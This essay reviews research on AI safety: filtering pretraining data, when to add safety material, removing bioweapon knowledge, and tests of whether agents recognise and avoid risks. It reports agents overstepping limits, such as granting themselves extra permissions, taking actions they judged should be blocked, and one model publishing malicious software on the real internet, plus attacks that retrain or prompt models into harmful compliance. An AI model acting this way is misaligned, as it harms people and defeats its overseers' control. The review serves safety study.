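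The models had 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. After standard safety training, almost none of them complied with harmful requests. The researchers then trained them briefly on harmless mathematics problems and tested them again. Each row of the table from the third onwards adds one kind of text to the row above.

| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
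| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags | about 8% |

The model trained only on the safest pages did worse than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues think it had not learned how to respond to harmful patterns because it had never encountered them. This is plausible, but the gap is only five percentage points, and the safest pages also lack a good deal of harmless information.

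Most of the improvement came from the added text. That text both describes harm and demonstrates how to respond to it, so the experiment can't show how much the model would have gained from descriptions alone. Timing also mattered, since about 30% of harmful requests succeeded when the researchers used the tags only in later training.

### When to introduce it

Children usually learn about ordinary things before they learn about massacres, and a model might also benefit from learning ordinary language first. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, starting with safe text only. They introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and other safety material at the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

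With ordinary text generation, the models first given the material 20% or 60% of the way through training were the safest before any further training. The model that was never given it was the least safe, which agrees with the result for the safest pages. After brief training on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. But when a program used the warning tags to steer the model, including the tags from the beginning worked best.

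Sam and colleagues offer an explanation for each result but have not tested either one. Early safety material may compete with learning basic language and leave the model with shallow rules. A tag, by contrast, is useful only if the model reliably associates it with harmful text, and longer training strengthens that association.

A later start also meant less safety material in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. However, the earliest start wasn't best throughout, which suggests that quantity wasn't the only factor.

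### Taking the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report a case where removing harmful text worked, although the discussion so far makes removal look like a mistake. They wanted to keep a model from learning facts that could help someone make a biological weapon, even if a user who had downloaded the model tried to train those facts back in.

Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of words common in text about biological threats. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored some of them. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens.

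The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%, so they removed every question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strictly filtered one 34.7% and the mildly filtered one 33.9%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering roughly halved the model's lead over guessing. When the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, filtering reduced its score to about the level of chance. Filtering hardly changed the model's general ability.

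The filtered models also resisted learning the missing material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That is more than ten times as much training as models protected by later safety training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a large amount of training for a determined attacker, though good training text may be expensive to obtain.

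Filtering did not stop a model from using facts supplied to it. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models the scientific abstract that contained each answer, and the filtered models answered well. A model that can search the web could find such an abstract itself. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, did stop models from using the supplied facts, but no combination of safeguards worked when a model was both trained further and given the text.

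They also added false biology to the training data, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. This had no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false text still made the models familiar enough with biological vocabulary to exploit clues in the test.

### Do the results conflict?

The experiments measured different things, although they seem to support opposite policies. The biology questions test knowledge that someone would need to cause harm. The toxicity scores and the tests with harmful requests mostly measure what a model tends to write.

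O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the results differ because only some harmful behavior depends on precise information. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them. A model needs no precise information to be abusive or to try to comply with a bad request. It can insult people using words it learned from harmless text.

They tested this idea on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. The filtered model resisted further training on harmful answers only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt containing examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. This fits their account, but the models were small, and the researchers warn against assuming the same of the most advanced ones.

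Text about AI systems seems to directly affect how a model is inclined to behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports on models trained with extra documents about misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. These documents made up about 1% of the training text and raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 51% on one set of questions. Removing discussion of AI from the training text lowered the rate, from 40% to 22% on another set, and adding documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered it sharply.

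Filtering can therefore change an inclination, but this doesn't establish whether the change would survive further training, as the gap in biology knowledge did. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studied the removal of dangerous abilities, offers the hypothesis that its results probably extend to filtering for misalignment. That is more optimistic than the account in *Deep Ignorance*.

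None of these experiments measured recognition, prediction, ability and inclination in the same models. In particular, nobody tested whether the models that knew less about biological threats were also worse at noticing a dangerous request. If they were, the filter would suit a model that strangers can download and retrain, but it could be a poor choice for a laboratory agent that has to notice when a procedure is going wrong. Similarly, if the plant agent's designers removed every account of a burst tank from its training data, the agent would have as much trouble foreseeing a rupture as planning one.

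### Rules learned from a warning light

A model may know a lot about harm and still not use that knowledge when it acts. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) put two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, in five small grid worlds. The models could see the layout and the reward, but a hidden rule determined their real score. In one grid, a box blocked the short path to the goal. Pushing the box down into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck, earned a visible reward of 45 but a real score of 35. A detour two steps longer earned 43 on both.

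In the main method, a model made three attempts and then learned which steps had been dangerous, but not why or how dangerous they were. It used these warnings to write a short list of rules, followed the rules in the next three attempts, and then revised them once. Without feedback, Claude behaved unsafely in four of the five grids, and telling it to think step by step did not help. With the warnings, its median number of dangerous steps in the last round was zero in every grid. Both models also learned to avoid triggering warnings in five written scenarios, including a database migration and a compliance review.

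In the grid with the box, Claude may well have been able to predict that the box would get stuck. The instructions included the game's name, Sokoban, and the rule that the player can push boxes but not pull them, and accounts of Sokoban often explain that a box in a corner is stuck. But nothing in the task indicated that a stuck box mattered, so Claude needed the warning to learn what its designer cared about.

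The rules the models wrote could be too narrow. After the first round, Claude noted that entering the box's square from the north pushed the box into a dangerous position. In the next version, Claude wrote only that entering from the north was dangerous and entering from the west was safe. That is true of this grid, but in another grid a push from the west could put the box in a corner.

Gallego also reports that models that reviewed their attempts using only the reward became less safe. In one grid, Claude started with the best possible real score, 20, and fell to −10 within two rounds. But the comparison is flawed because, after every attempt, these models received a message that there had been no safety warnings, whatever they had done. They were reasoning from a false record of safety, like an agent that learned from the plant's log without knowing about the interlock.

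The method tolerated false alarms fairly well. When half of all harmless steps also triggered a warning, the average real score fell by 15%, although it fell by 59% in the worst-affected grid. Gallego did not test missed warnings and expects them to be worse than false alarms. The rules cover only failures the agent has already experienced.

### Seeing the danger and acting anyway

Many safety tests record only whether an agent did something harmful, not why. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna et al., 2026) measures whether a model notices a risk separately from whether it acts safely. The researchers stop a recorded task just before a risky step and have a model write its next thought and action. A panel of language models then judges whether the thought identified the risk and whether the action was safe. The researchers also vary the situation, for example by changing how many people an action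 would affect or whether it is reversible. The model can achieve the goal safely in some versions but not in others, so a model that refused everything would not do well.

*OpenSkillRisk* (2026) measures how agents handle unsafe add-ons, which are instructions and code obtained from third parties. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave a warning and completed the task safely in about 74% of cases. In about 17%, it took the risky action without showing awareness of the risk. Stronger systems generally had fewer of these failures. The results also depended on the software that ran the model, so testing the model alone could give a misleading picture of the agent.

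Agents seem to do better when a danger has a clear boundary. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) reports tests of agents based on 12 models in automatically generated scenarios. Attempts to make them carry out dangerous actions succeeded nearly 60% of the time. The rates were lower for more explicit violations, such as an agent giving itself extra permissions. The agents were weaker when a risk developed over a long task. The scenarios were designed to expose failures, so 60% is not an estimate of how often agents do harm in ordinary use.

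Better recognition would help when a model fails because it doesn't notice a danger, but some failures happen after the model has recognised it. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) examines cases in which a model judges that an action should be blocked and still prefers to take it. The researchers could read safety information from the model's internal activity while it was choosing, so the model had not lost that information. Altering the activity behind its safety judgements changed those judgements a lot but its choices much less. Altering activity more directly connected with choosing changed its choices more, and more reliably.

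This is a problem for anyone who tests an agent by questioning it. If the plant agent correctly said that nobody should open B, that would be evidence of recognition, and perhaps of foresight, but only weak evidence that the agent would leave B shut.

One remedy would be to give the agent a forecast of each action's consequences before it acts. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tests this with seven prediction models, varying how far ahead they predict and whether they are given the safety rules. Even reliable predictions did not ensure safer behaviour, because the agent did not always use them when deciding what to do. An agent could receive an accurate forecast that opening the valve will burst the tank, and open the valve anyway. A shield that used the forecast would block the action whatever the agent decided, if the forecast was right.

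### When the description does not match the situation

A written warning helps an agent only if the agent connects it with the situation it faces. One of the grids in Gallego's experiment contained whisky, which made 90% of the agent's later moves random. The instructions called the whisky only an "item" worth 5 points and marked it with a W. A language model's training text includes plenty about drunkenness, but nothing in the grid showed that the W stood for whisky. Without feedback, both models took the item every time.

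Valve B may look just as harmless to the plant agent. An accident report describes a burst tank, the damage and the investigation, and is written by people who already knew the outcome. The agent would have only a list of valve numbers and pressures, with the tank three rooms away. To use the report, it would have to work out that opening B would lead to the same kind of accident.

An agent can also recognise a harm but misjudge its own situation, as Mythos 5 did when it published malicious software on the real internet, which it took to be a simulation. More text about the dangers of malicious software would probably not have helped, because the mistake was about whether the internet was real.

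Text can describe harms that have never happened, because people imagine disasters as well as recording them. It also explains mechanisms, and a model might combine two of them to predict an accident that nobody has described. If one document gives a tank's pressure limit as 5 bar and another shows the tank connected to a pipe at 8 bar, a model with both facts could infer that the tank would rupture, even if no such tank had ever burst.

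Text can make something harmful look safe when nobody has yet discovered how it causes harm. Medical writing from 1959 would have described thalidomide as an unusually safe sedative, because doctors did not yet know that it caused severe birth defects. A model trained on that writing would have seen many documents in favour of the drug and had no reason to warn a pregnant woman against it.
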